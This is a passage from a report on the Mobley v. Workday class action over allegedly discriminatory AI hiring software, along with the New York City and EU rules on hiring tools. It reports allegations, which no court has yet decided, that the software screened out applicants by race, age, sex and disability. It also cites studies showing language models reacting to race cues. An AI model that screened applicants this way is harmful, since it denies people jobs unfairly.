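In November 2025, the plaintiffs asked to add claims of sex discrimination. On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin let most of the challenged claims continue. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she held that California law could make Workday directly liable even when the applicant and the job were in other states, because it allegedly ran the tools from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens people out based on signs of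 illness, such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. Sellers reports that the claims concerning women, Black applicants and people over 40 remain.

In July, the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. On September 14, the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of applicants, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. On November 10, Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up a separate group of more than 15,000 people with age claims. The hearing on both requests is set for March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software is biased.

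According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It also says that plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. This second argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants would report rejection or silence whether or not the feature was biased. The plaintiffs cite about 27 million job offers from 356 million applications in 2024, or one offer for every 13 applications.

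Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs say could have revealed his race. Karvonen and Marks found that a line about Morehouse or another historically Black college changed language models' decisions in favour of those applicants. This supports the claim that a college can act as a cue to race, but not the alleged bias against Black applicants. Karvonen and Marks didn't test Workday's software.

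Workday's own bias tests might help settle the matter, but the plaintiffs can't see the data. A magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

Employers can still be liable for discrimination when their vendor is also liable. A lawyer quoted by Sellers says the federal employment discrimination agency has made clear that employers are liable for vendors' mistakes. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Connecticut has gone further and, since October 1, 2026, has barred employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

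### Rules in New York and the European Union

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that make hiring or promotion decisions or substantially help make them. Employers must have an independent auditor test such a tool within the year before they use it. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit includes impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

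The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and still comply, although other discrimination laws would apply. The city's rules also let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which could hide job-by-job disparities like those the Stanford researchers found. Mills reports that violations carry civil penalties of up to $1,500 each, charged daily, and that a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found fault with enforcement.

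The EU's AI Act goes further, but its main hiring rules don't apply yet. It classifies AI systems for recruitment, selection, promotion and dismissal as high-risk, according to ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence*. The obligations for these systems were due to apply in August 2026. An amending law published on July 24, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The new date for employment systems is December 2, 2027, according to the European Commission's account of the political agreement, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*.

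The amendments also extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could make audits easier, especially for race and disability, which European data protection law treats as sensitive information.

The Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, and it addresses the risk that overseers may trust a system too readily. Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that this risk is real, since their participants mostly copied the recommendations they were supposed to review but chose fairly evenly when they had none. An employer could therefore have recruiters judge a sample of applications before seeing the model's answers, then check whether their disagreements with the model favour one gender.
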